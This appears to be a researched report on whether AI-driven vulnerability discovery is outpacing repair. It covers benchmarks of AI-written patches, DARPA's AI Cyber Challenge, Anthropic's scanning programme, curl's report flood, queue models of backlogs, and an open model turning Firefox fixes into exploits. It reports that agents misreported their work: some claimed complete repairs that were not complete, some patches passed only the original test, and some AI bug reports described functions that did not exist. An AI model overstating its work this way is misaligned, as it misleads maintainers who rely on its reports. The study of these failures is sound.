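Christian Brauner, who helps to maintain that part of the kernel, was unlikely to accept the proposal as written because he couldn't see who would use such a complicated setting. He suggested that the kernel should always make a copy. Guzik wanted to go further. Most machines never need much of the code that the kernel makes available to ordinary users, so he argued that the kernel should block access to it by default. Jann Horn supported Falcato's proposal and saw restrictions on single features as steps towards Guzik's goal.

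Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, stressed that the recent flaws were all in networking and cryptography code that mishandled shared data, not in splice itself. In *vmsplice*, Torvalds (2026) still wanted to limit splice so that such mistakes would no longer matter, though he admitted that some users might need the speed and that he might have to reverse the change. By then Brauner had accepted a narrower restriction, on a related function, into a development branch for Linux 7.2. Removing a kind of flaw can mean removing something people use, and the developers who must agree to it often don't know in advance how many people use it.

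Memory-safe languages remove a much larger group of mistakes. Google has been moving Android's new code to Rust and similar languages for several years. It reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. By Google's count, the yearly number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, which suggests that the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

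The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell even though Google left most of the C and C++ in place. Google concentrated on new code, which tends to have more undiscovered flaws because people have had less time to find them. This approach avoids most of the rewriting that critics reasonably say takes too long. Mozilla couldn't rewrite all of Firefox, and the kernel is even harder to replace.

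AI may weaken that strategy. In the years Google's figures cover, old code yielded fewer flaws partly because people and fuzzers had already found what they could. Newer AI models have since found some very old flaws in Firefox. Over the next few years, more flaws could therefore turn up in old C and C++ code than Android's record suggests, even if developers add no new ones. Developers will have to keep searching that code while they replace the riskiest parts.

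In the meantime, developers can sandbox an old image library without rewriting it. But a sandbox depends on whatever enforces it. Cloud companies often separate customers' programs with containers, which share one kernel. Canonical warned that Fragnesia might help an attacker break out of a container, although nobody had published a working example.

Changing the language also does little about errors of logic. Fragnesia's finders called it a "logic bug" in the announcement that James (2026) sent to a public security mailing list. A Rust programmer could also forget to pass on the marker for shared memory. The team could design its data types so that the compiler rejected any write to shared memory, but somebody would first have to recognise the rule. For the compiler to catch a missing permission check, somebody would have to specify in the code who may delete a file.

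Developers can still deal with some logic errors all at once by changing a program's design. For example, a program can send every request to delete a file through one function that checks permission, so programmers adding features don't have to remember the check. Mozilla's protected JavaScript objects work in a similar way, and so does the kernel's new practice of copying data before encrypting it, which its developers adopted without switching from C to another language.

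## How good are the fixes that AI systems write?

Changing a program's design is slow and can't prevent every mistake, so most flaws still need their own patch. AI systems now write many of these patches. A good patch must meet four requirements: the patched program compiles, the reported attack no longer works, the rest of the program still does its job, and other attacks on the same weakness also fail. A computer can check the first two in minutes by compiling the program and rerunning the attack. The other two take much more work to check, because nobody has a complete list of what a program should do or of the inputs that could trigger the flaw.

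### How a bad patch can pass

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that met the first two requirements but failed the others. The patch was for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, which translates a program into simple instructions and then runs them. When a program passes many values to a function, the translator has to pack them into a list. In one case it miscounted and didn't pack them, so the next stage treated a single value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the count. An AI agent instead added a check where the program had crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but other functions could still crash in the same way. With the agent's patch, if the first value was itself a list, the program treated it as the full set and gave a wrong answer without warning.

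SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs, reruns only the original attack, so a patch that blocks only that attack counts as a success. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. For 92 of the flaws, the developers' own fix was outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64% of those cases, the agent still passed by patching the listed functions.

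Shen and colleagues built a stricter test from 213 flaws. They used fuzzers to generate other attacks that triggered each flaw, often more than 30. They also ran harmless inputs, on which the patched program had to give the same output as a copy they had repaired by hand. Across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the reported attack, but only 45.3% passed every check. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best: 97.2% of its patches stopped the reported attack, 81.7% also stopped the related attacks, and 59.2% did both and kept the program working. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 a flaw increased that last figure to only 61.5%.

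These flaws are harder than average to fix, because the researchers chose ones whose real cause lay away from the crash. The 45.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI patches work in general. The test was also too lenient in places, and when the researchers read the Codex patches that passed, they found that 7.1% still left part of the cause in place.

Remembering published patches may also inflate agents' scores on older benchmarks. About a quarter of the agents' SEC-bench patches were nearly identical to the developers'. Some of that could be coincidence, since a missing size check often has one obvious repair. To rule out copying, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code, and the close matches almost disappeared. Another recent benchmark, *CWE-bench* (2026), requires agents to find the flaw themselves before repairing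 it, and counts a patch only if it blocks the exploit and preserves the program's behaviour.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, before most of these stricter tests existed, the US military research agency DARPA held the largest public trial of automatic repair, the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems worked for about six days without human help on open-source programs written in C and Java. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that no model could have seen them before.

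The systems found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The repairs covered 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and repaired 25%. The average patch took 45 minutes. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches, all for Java programs.

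DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including an input that only triggered a flaw, so $152 is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired, though the money also paid for finding flaws and for several teams repairing the same one.

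The count of 43 also leaves out the bad patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition written partly by members of the winning team, reports the share of each team's patches that were accurate. The winner, Team Atlanta, managed 83.8% and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, 79.2%. Two other teams fell below a third, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two programs. Shellphish got every patch right. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, but it also filtered its patches strictly and may have had easier flaws to repair.

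Zhang and colleagues then gave the planted flaws to two simpler agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and had two people check every patch that passed the automatic tests. The reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's. Some patches put a limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause. Another patch, in an image library, stopped a crash but produced wrong colours along some edges. The project's own tests missed the colour error, presumably because nobody had thought to test for it.

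In one encouraging case, the same overflow appeared in five places within one large function of a program called shadowsocks. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five together, including places for which they had no working attack. Human developers often skip this search for variants.

### Patches that projects accepted

Meta (2025) reports that Google's first published attempt to repair fuzzing crashes with a language model succeeded on only 15% of them. In October 2025, Popa and Flynn reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that a newer Google agent had got 72 security fixes into open-source projects in six months, some in programs with millions of lines of code. Developers' decisions to accept AI patches are useful evidence because people who know a program can judge a patch better than most automatic tests.

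Google DeepMind's CodeMender uses a debugger and other tools to look for the cause of a flaw. It then checks its patch with fuzzing, tests that compare the program's behaviour before and after the patch, and a second model that looks for unwanted changes. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, so the 72 fixes show what CodeMender and expert reviewers could do together. Google didn't publish how many patches its reviewers discarded or the projects refused, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

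The agent can also make broader repairs. Google used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited a buffer overflow to break into iPhones. The annotations make the compiler insert size checks, which make most overflows in that code useless to an attacker.

Google began selling CodeMender as a managed service in July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). A week later, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that OSS-Fuzz would send patches along with its reports of memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs. Google tests whether each patch builds, stops the crash and passes the project's tests, and its engineers review the patches during the trial period. It sends nothing to projects that refuse AI-written code.

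Athena, a coalition led by the security company Chainguard, had developed over 2,000 patches for 500 open-source projects by June 2026, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Because this figure counts patches written, it is weaker evidence of quality than Google's much smaller count of patches accepted.

### Do half of AI patches fail?

The most widely discussed study of AI patches is FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The password-manager company 1Password published it in August 2026 and revised it in late October. Bressers (2026) interviewed one of its authors that October in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

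Hoodlet and his colleagues chose six serious flaws, including Copy Fail. All had become public within the previous two months, so the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes in training. Each one needed changes in several places. The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 540 patches apiece for every flaw, under 27 combinations of settings and instructions, and then discarded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had apparently looked up the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

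| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the patches in the last row failed to close the flaw. Fewer than 5% of all patches introduced a new flaw, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. The "half" in the headline is in one sense too favourable, because a developer would also have to reject or rework many of the patches that changed the program's behaviour. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. For Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered certain characters out of the input, whereas a sound fix would have replaced the unsafe component that processed it.

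But the study doesn't establish how AI patches turn out in general, because it used difficult repairs and deliberately gave the models some false information. The false information explains only a little of the failure, since accurate guidance raised the share of clean patches to just 31%, while false guidance lowered it to 15%. The choice of flaws matters more, because results varied widely among the six, and even a thousand attempts at each are little help in predicting results for another flaw. Reviewers also told 1Password that its cost limits and default tools might have held the models back.

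CyberScoop pointed out that the study didn't include the strongest models, such as Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, and it failed about two in five of their tasks, so using a stronger model doesn't remove the problem.

An attempt in the FLAWED study cost between two and three dollars on average, including automatic tests. At the average success rate, a developer could expect one clean patch from about four attempts, for roughly $10 in total, but would still have to identify which one it was. Anthropic told 1Password that writing patches had outpaced verifying them, and that experts should still make the final decision. Automatic selection can help a little. When Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) had a model choose among patches from several agents, the chosen patches usually did at least as well as those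 from the best single agent, and about three candidates were enough.

### Attack and repair on the same flaws

None of these results shows whether AI is better at repairing a flaw than at attacking it. BountyBench, an earlier benchmark, has separate tasks for finding, exploiting and patching flaws. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) paired attack and repair on each flaw, then tested whether the repairs survived further attacks.

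The study began with 209 memory-safety flaws that were already public. An attack counted as successful if it visibly triggered the flaw, and a repair did if the patched program built and no longer showed the same signs of attack.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Two models were better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them, and one was better at repairing them, though GPT-5.3-Codex's lead of 14 could be due to chance. The gap was much wider for some kinds of flaw. For example, Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws that involved using memory after it had been freed, but repaired only 11 of them. These repair counts cover only the first two requirements of a good patch, so a stricter test would probably lower them.

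To avoid flaws that models might have encountered in training, Heldt and colleagues also tested seven AI systems in five environments that weren't public. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some that vendors hadn't yet repaired, and the fifth was a protocol the researchers had altered. Each attempt earned a score between 0 and 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working. Average repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments (0.500 against 0.333, and 0.379 against 0.324). Attack scores were higher in the other three, where repair averaged zero in two and 0.083 in the third, against 0.603 for attack in that third environment.

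Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600 for attack and 0.217 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133 for attack and 0.233 for repair. In a separate set of cryptographic challenges, repair scores were higher than attack scores in both environments.

These attack and repair scores don't share a scale. An attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender has to block every such input without breaking anything else. The researchers also divided partial credit differently for each role, so half marks for a repair aren't equivalent to half marks for an attack. Even pass-or-fail results depend on what counts as a pass. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites a set of 23 contests in which AI defenders patched 54.3% of flaws while AI attackers broke in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant once they had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion.

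Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well enough to verify the repairs, and models that had done well on earlier benchmarks. Their five environments show that a system can be good at exploiting a flaw but unable to repair it, and that whether a system is better at exploiting or repairing can depend on the software. The sample is too small to estimate how often systems are better at one or the other across the world's software.

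The researchers also looked for periods between tests when the code stayed the same and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of 524 such periods (18%), another exploit they tried still worked. Many of these periods come from the same sessions, and some contain half-finished repairs, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished patches. But the result shows that testing only the original exploit can miss others that still work.

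In another experiment, an AI attacker could read each patch before responding. It won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but it was also credited with a win whenever a patch failed to build or broke the program. The researchers checked the state of the patch closely in only five rounds, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks on a working repair.

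The agents often overrated their own repairs. In the nonpublic environments, they claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, but nine of those repairs earned less than full marks. Giving GPT-6 Sol structured instructions for reviewing its work, instead of general ones, improved one repair out of nine. Self-review is therefore a weak substitute for tests that someone else wrote.

### Does repair improve as fast as attack?

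Heldt and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex and the newer GPT-5.5 with the same harness on the same 209 flaws. Successful attacks rose from 161 to 201, while successful repairs rose from 175 to 178. The older model had left 34 flaws unrepaired, so repairs could have risen by much more.

But a test that only reruns the original attack can hide progress in repair. *PatchBench* includes a newer and an older or weaker model from each of three companies, all using the same open-source harness:

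| Models compared | Stopped the reported attack | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% and 98.1% | 42.3% and 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.8 | 85.9% and 93.0% | 38.0% and 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash | 57.7% and 77.9% | 31.5% and 44.1% |

OpenAI's models barely improved by the first measure, but by the second, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired over a third more flaws than GPT-5. GPT-5.5 may likewise write better patches than its predecessor in ways that Heldt and colleagues' count of 178 doesn't reflect.

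Team Atlanta found that AI systems steadily improved at repairing the 63 planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33, and the best agents of February 2026 repaired about 45. Among patches that passed the automatic tests, the share that reviewers judged wrong fell from 38% to about 20%. The wrong patches most often failed by changing what the program normally does.

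Attack has probably improved faster than repair. Exploit counts more than doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym and rose nearly sixfold in OpenAI's Linux search. Repair scores started near 50%, so they can't grow by such multiples, and comparing the remaining failures is fairer. From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5, failed attacks fell by 83%, from 48 to eight. Failed repairs fell by about 40% in Team Atlanta's tests and by 28% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both over longer periods of development. These figures come from different tests of different flaws, and the only direct comparison of attack and repair covers a single pair of models.

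Evidence on the newest generation is even thinner. In Heldt and colleagues' five nonpublic environments, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.133 for attack and 0.200 for repair, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, but the averages cover different mixes of runs. Nobody has yet published a strict test of both attack and repair across several generations. For now, developers can easily draft patches with AI, but someone still has to check each one, so better drafts alone won't clear the backlog.

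## Can maintainers check and repair flaws as fast as they are reported?

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, do most of this checking. Anthropic has published the fullest record of how well they are keeping up, with counts of flaws at each step from when a model flags a possible flaw to when a patch is finished.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic published these figures that day:

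| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected, of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, known to be patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws they knew about, or 14%. Those 75 were only 0.3% of the 23,019 findings, but nobody had told maintainers about most of the rest. The first backlog was at Anthropic, where about 4,450 findings that the model rated high or critical still needed a human check and another 827 confirmed ones had yet to be reported to maintainers.

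The 530 also include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked for the model's findings without waiting for a review. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these unreviewed findings, and the model rated 175 of them as serious.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had to respond. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

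In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He suspected that something was wrong with the data and objected that Anthropic hadn't released enough detail for outsiders to check.

### Five months later

In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The share of reports with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

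The 90-day window no longer explains why the older reports remain unpatched. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, about 970 of those 1,596 reports would still have no known patch after more than five months. Vendors nearly always met Project Zero's deadline, but that team spread its reports over many years.

Some of the 970 may not be real flaws waiting for repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and warns that they may include false alarms. It also explains that its total number of reports fell from October to November because it removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so the May total probably contained duplicates too.

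Anthropic still had a backlog of findings to report. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of them. Other people had already reported some of the rest, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) judges the record more harshly. It counts only 217 fixes, up by 15 since September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings over the same period. The count comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which omits most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends and so probably lags behind the total of 629. Anthropic also updates the ledger irregularly. An earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), noted that it was not updated between late May and about the start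 of September.

VulnCheck also noticed that the number of findings marked as duplicates had jumped from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic uses that label when a finding matches another of its own, but VulnCheck took the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found it partly justified and partly based on a misreading. KIberblick adds that outsiders can't count the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own software.

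Companies that repair their own code seem to work much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and drafts fixes, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic didn't publish how serious the flaws were or how many the customers had found, so their backlogs may have been growing too.

### What accurate reports did to curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program and library that moves data over the internet, and now works on it full-time. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. His posts show how one small team's work changed as flaw reports made with AI improved.

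At first the problem was false reports. In a May 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg wrote that curl still hadn't received one valid security report made with AI help, and that he would ban anyone who sent AI "slop". One typical report described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. In one week that December, the team confirmed none of the twelve reports submitted through HackerOne, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, although some good reports came by other routes. In late January 2026, the project announced the end of its bug bounty, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*.

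By spring the false reports had almost disappeared, but the total kept rising. In April Stenberg wrote that the slop had been replaced by a "plain security report tsunami", as quoted by Willison (2026). In May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, which would have been two months' worth two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. By the end of that month curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

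Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones. Maintainers have to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code and explain it to users. In the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that each report takes hours to days, but noted that the fix is usually quick once the curl team has confirmed the flaw. Better AI-written patches would therefore save the team only part of the work.

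Duplicate reports add to maintainers' workload, because several people run the same tools on the same code. Fixes also lead to more reports. As soon as curl announces new flaws and their fixes, researchers have their models search for similar mistakes and for anything the fixes missed. This work is useful, but the same few maintainers have to handle every result.

Mythos Preview produced few new reports for curl's maintainers when someone first ran it on curl in May. It examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year, so Mythos Preview was searching code from which many bugs had already been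 removed. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, though he thought AI tools in general had become far better than older code analysers.

In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner, the company's scanning service for open-source projects, found a much worse flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that the curl team had rated high. The team confirmed it within hours on 15 September. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that curl would bring its next release forward to fix it along with 21 less serious flaws, and the fix reached users on 14 October. Many flaws had remained after the first Mythos scan, even though that scan found few.

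By then the team had already tried refusing all reports during July. Stenberg wrote that he and his colleagues felt relief within days and could work on new features again. He admitted they couldn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no new companies signed up.

Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other autumn posts that he hopes this will bring in more people to judge reports and check fixes. Public reporting also gives attackers longer to exploit a flaw before the fix ships, a risk he accepts only for these less serious flaws.

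On 5 November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all, and rejected one that would have led the team to introduce the flaw it described. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why it confirmed so few. But 41 of the reports identified something that needed fixing, and 11 of those bugs were still unrepaired when Stenberg wrote about the reports. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to write the fix.

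By late November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl for the year. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of them, so rewriting curl in Rust would have spared the team only a small part of this work.

Curl's maintainers have more or less kept up, but only with very long working hours, a month without reports and less secrecy for most flaws. Many projects are worse off than curl, which has customers who pay some of its developers. Stenberg lists 27 other projects that face the same overload, including Python, Git and Wireshark. He also quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security products, for one large business application. Scanning it cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Just sorting them, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

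### Larger teams

The Linux kernel has far more developers than curl, but they have struggled too. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reported that the kernel's maintainers were "completely overwhelmed". Part of the increase in vulnerabilities comes from how the kernel's developers count them. They issue their own CVE numbers and treat almost any bug that can affect a running system as a possible vulnerability, as Canonical pointed out in a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

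Canonical has to get those fixes into Ubuntu, so in September it announced that it was moving to a two-week cycle for kernel updates. Because a proper patch takes longer, it also aims to give users a safe way to protect themselves, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public.

Early signs suggest that the pressure on the kernel may be easing. In November Torvalds thought the worst might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that BPF, one part of the kernel, had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But fixes need review, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that one reviewer gave up that work because poor AI-written patches were wasting too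 much time. Sloppy submissions were still reaching the kernel as patches, even if they may have vanished from curl's security reports.

Large companies have responded by releasing many more fixes. Microsoft released a record 622 in its July update, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). In spring, 167 fixes in one update had been close to a record. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, put out over five times as many patches as usual in one release, according to Anthropic. By 13 November, the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000.

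These figures show that well-funded vendors can repair far more flaws than they used to, but companies rarely publish their backlogs, so it is unclear how many flaws are still waiting. Customers also have to install each release. According to Hendrix and Faler, Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found, which a volunteer project couldn't do.

Rushed patches can also break systems. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a network fault grounded flights across the country. Hendrix and Faler wrote that the outages suggested the rush to patch was causing damage, but there is little evidence for that as a general explanation. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the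 government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The director of national intelligence blamed patching for the NSA's outage, but officials didn't blame it for the others. This one confirmed case shows that Chismon's worry about botched repairs is realistic, but not that such failures have become common.

### The backlog as a queue

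Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the backlog of unrepaired flaws as a queue that grows without limit if flaws keep arriving faster than people repair them. A better search tool can cause a temporary surge in reports as it works through a program's old flaws. Reports keep coming after the surge because developers introduce new flaws as they write new code.

An example with invented numbers shows how a surge in flaw reports can subside. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a program. Each month it finds 10% of those it hasn't yet found, and the maintainers can repair up to 60.

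| After month | Found that month | Waiting for repair | Not yet found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 900 |
| 3 | 81 | 91 | 729 |
| 5 | 66 | 110 | 590 |
| 8 | 48 | 90 | 430 |
| 12 | 31 | 0 | 282 |

The backlog peaks near 110 flaws after five months and clears after about twelve. Until the peak, the team would seem to be falling steadily behind, even though it would catch up without hiring anybody. At the end, the program still has 282 flaws that the model hasn't found, but the maintainers can repair these as fast as the model finds them.

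Searching faster makes the surge worse if the repair rate stays the same. If the model finds 20% of the remaining flaws each month, the backlog peaks at nearly 380 flaws and takes about 17 months to clear. But an attacker with the same model would also find flaws sooner, so searching slowly isn't necessarily safer.

If a stronger model arrives every six months and exposes another 1,000 flaws, that adds an average of 167 a month, while the maintainers still repair 60. The backlog never clears, and it reaches about 470 after a year and 1,500 after two. The team can repair 360 flaws in six months, so the backlog stays bounded only if each new model exposes fewer than about 360.

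Real programs seem to follow different ones of these patterns. Firefox looks more like the one that clears, since GPT-6 Cyber found fewer than half as many high-severity flaws there as Mythos Preview had. The kernel could be closer to the other, because GPT-6 Cyber exploited far more of its flaws than an earlier model had. Torvalds hopes the flood has peaked, which would be more convincing if it still seemed true after another model came out.

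The example leaves out severity. Maintainers can repair the dangerous flaws first, so a queue of 1,500 trivial ones may do less harm than a queue of 20 serious ones. Most of curl's flaws are of low or medium severity. But somebody has to read a report before deciding that it can wait, and Faghani assumes that this sorting gets worse under pressure. In the model, its quality is

Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

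once the load L, the number of arriving flaws divided by the number the team can sort, exceeds 1. The constant γ sets how badly overload affects the team. If γ is 1 and twice as many flaws arrive as the team can sort, quality falls by half, and serious flaws start to wait behind minor ones.

The example also keeps repair at 60 a month, although teams can hire people, use AI to draft patches or remove a whole group of similar flaws at once. Faghani simulated an organisation with 260 connected systems in which AI made flaws appear eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.657, dividing the network so that break-ins spread less easily left 0.828, and doing both left 0.623. Faghani writes in the abstract that dividing a network can do more than faster repair, but faster repair did better in these results. The settings don't come from a real organisation, so the ranking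 could easily change.

The estimate also leaves out new code. If developers add 20 findable flaws a month, handling them takes a third of the team's capacity, which leaves less for older flaws. False alarms and duplicates also take up the team's time, even though they lead to no repairs.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues add attackers to the queue. In their model, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), flaws reach the repair team at random times, at an average rate γ, and the team can repair them at an average rate μ. The average time from finding a flaw to finishing its patch is then

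1 / (μ − γ)

A team that can repair 60 flaws a month and receives 50 will fix each one, on average, about three days after it is reported. If the team receives 59, the average rises to a month, even though it can still repair more than it receives. A team that is busy almost all the time has almost no spare capacity to handle a surge, such as the week in which curl received 18 reports in one day.

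While a flaw stays open, more attackers may start using it. Cosandal and colleagues show that if the number of attackers keeps growing at a steady rate, the expected number of attacks stays finite only when both the speed at which defenders find flaws and the spare repair capacity μ − γ exceed that rate. Otherwise, the expected number is infinite because a few flaws stay open for an exceptionally long time and the number of attackers in the model grows forever. The researchers also study a version in which attackers gradually lose interest, which seems more realistic for most flaws.

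In one of their examples, AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor, but the defenders still lose control. They repair flaws fast enough, but their search for flaws doesn't keep up with the growth in attackers. This qualifies Anthropic's claim that finding flaws no longer limits progress. The claim may be true for the projects Anthropic scans, but finding flaws can still limit progress on software that nobody has scanned.

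In the model, a defender who has to split a fixed budget between finding and repairing flaws does best when spare repair capacity equals the speed of finding. Most of the new AI money seems to go into finding. Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits can pay for AI tools that sort reports and draft patches, but curl's case suggests that experienced people are scarcer. Stenberg has asked the companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change.

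## Do fixes reach users before attackers can use them?

A published fix can put users in more danger until they install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Antipov (2026) writes in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that attackers have done this for decades, but that it used to take an expert who could work fast.

Open-source projects are the most exposed. When a company keeps its code secret, attackers can't compare the old and new versions until it releases the update, and users can start installing it at the same moment. An open-source project usually changes its public code first and ships the new version days or weeks later. Mozilla tries to make Firefox's security fixes less obvious by describing them as ordinary improvements, as KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains. This works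 only while few attackers can recognise a security fix by reading the code.

### What an open model did with Firefox's fixes

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether an attacker with little skill could now use this gap (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day the version came out. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users, then left it to work alone.

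The goal was a web page that, once opened, would steal a file from the visitor's computer without any further click. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could use the same access to take saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

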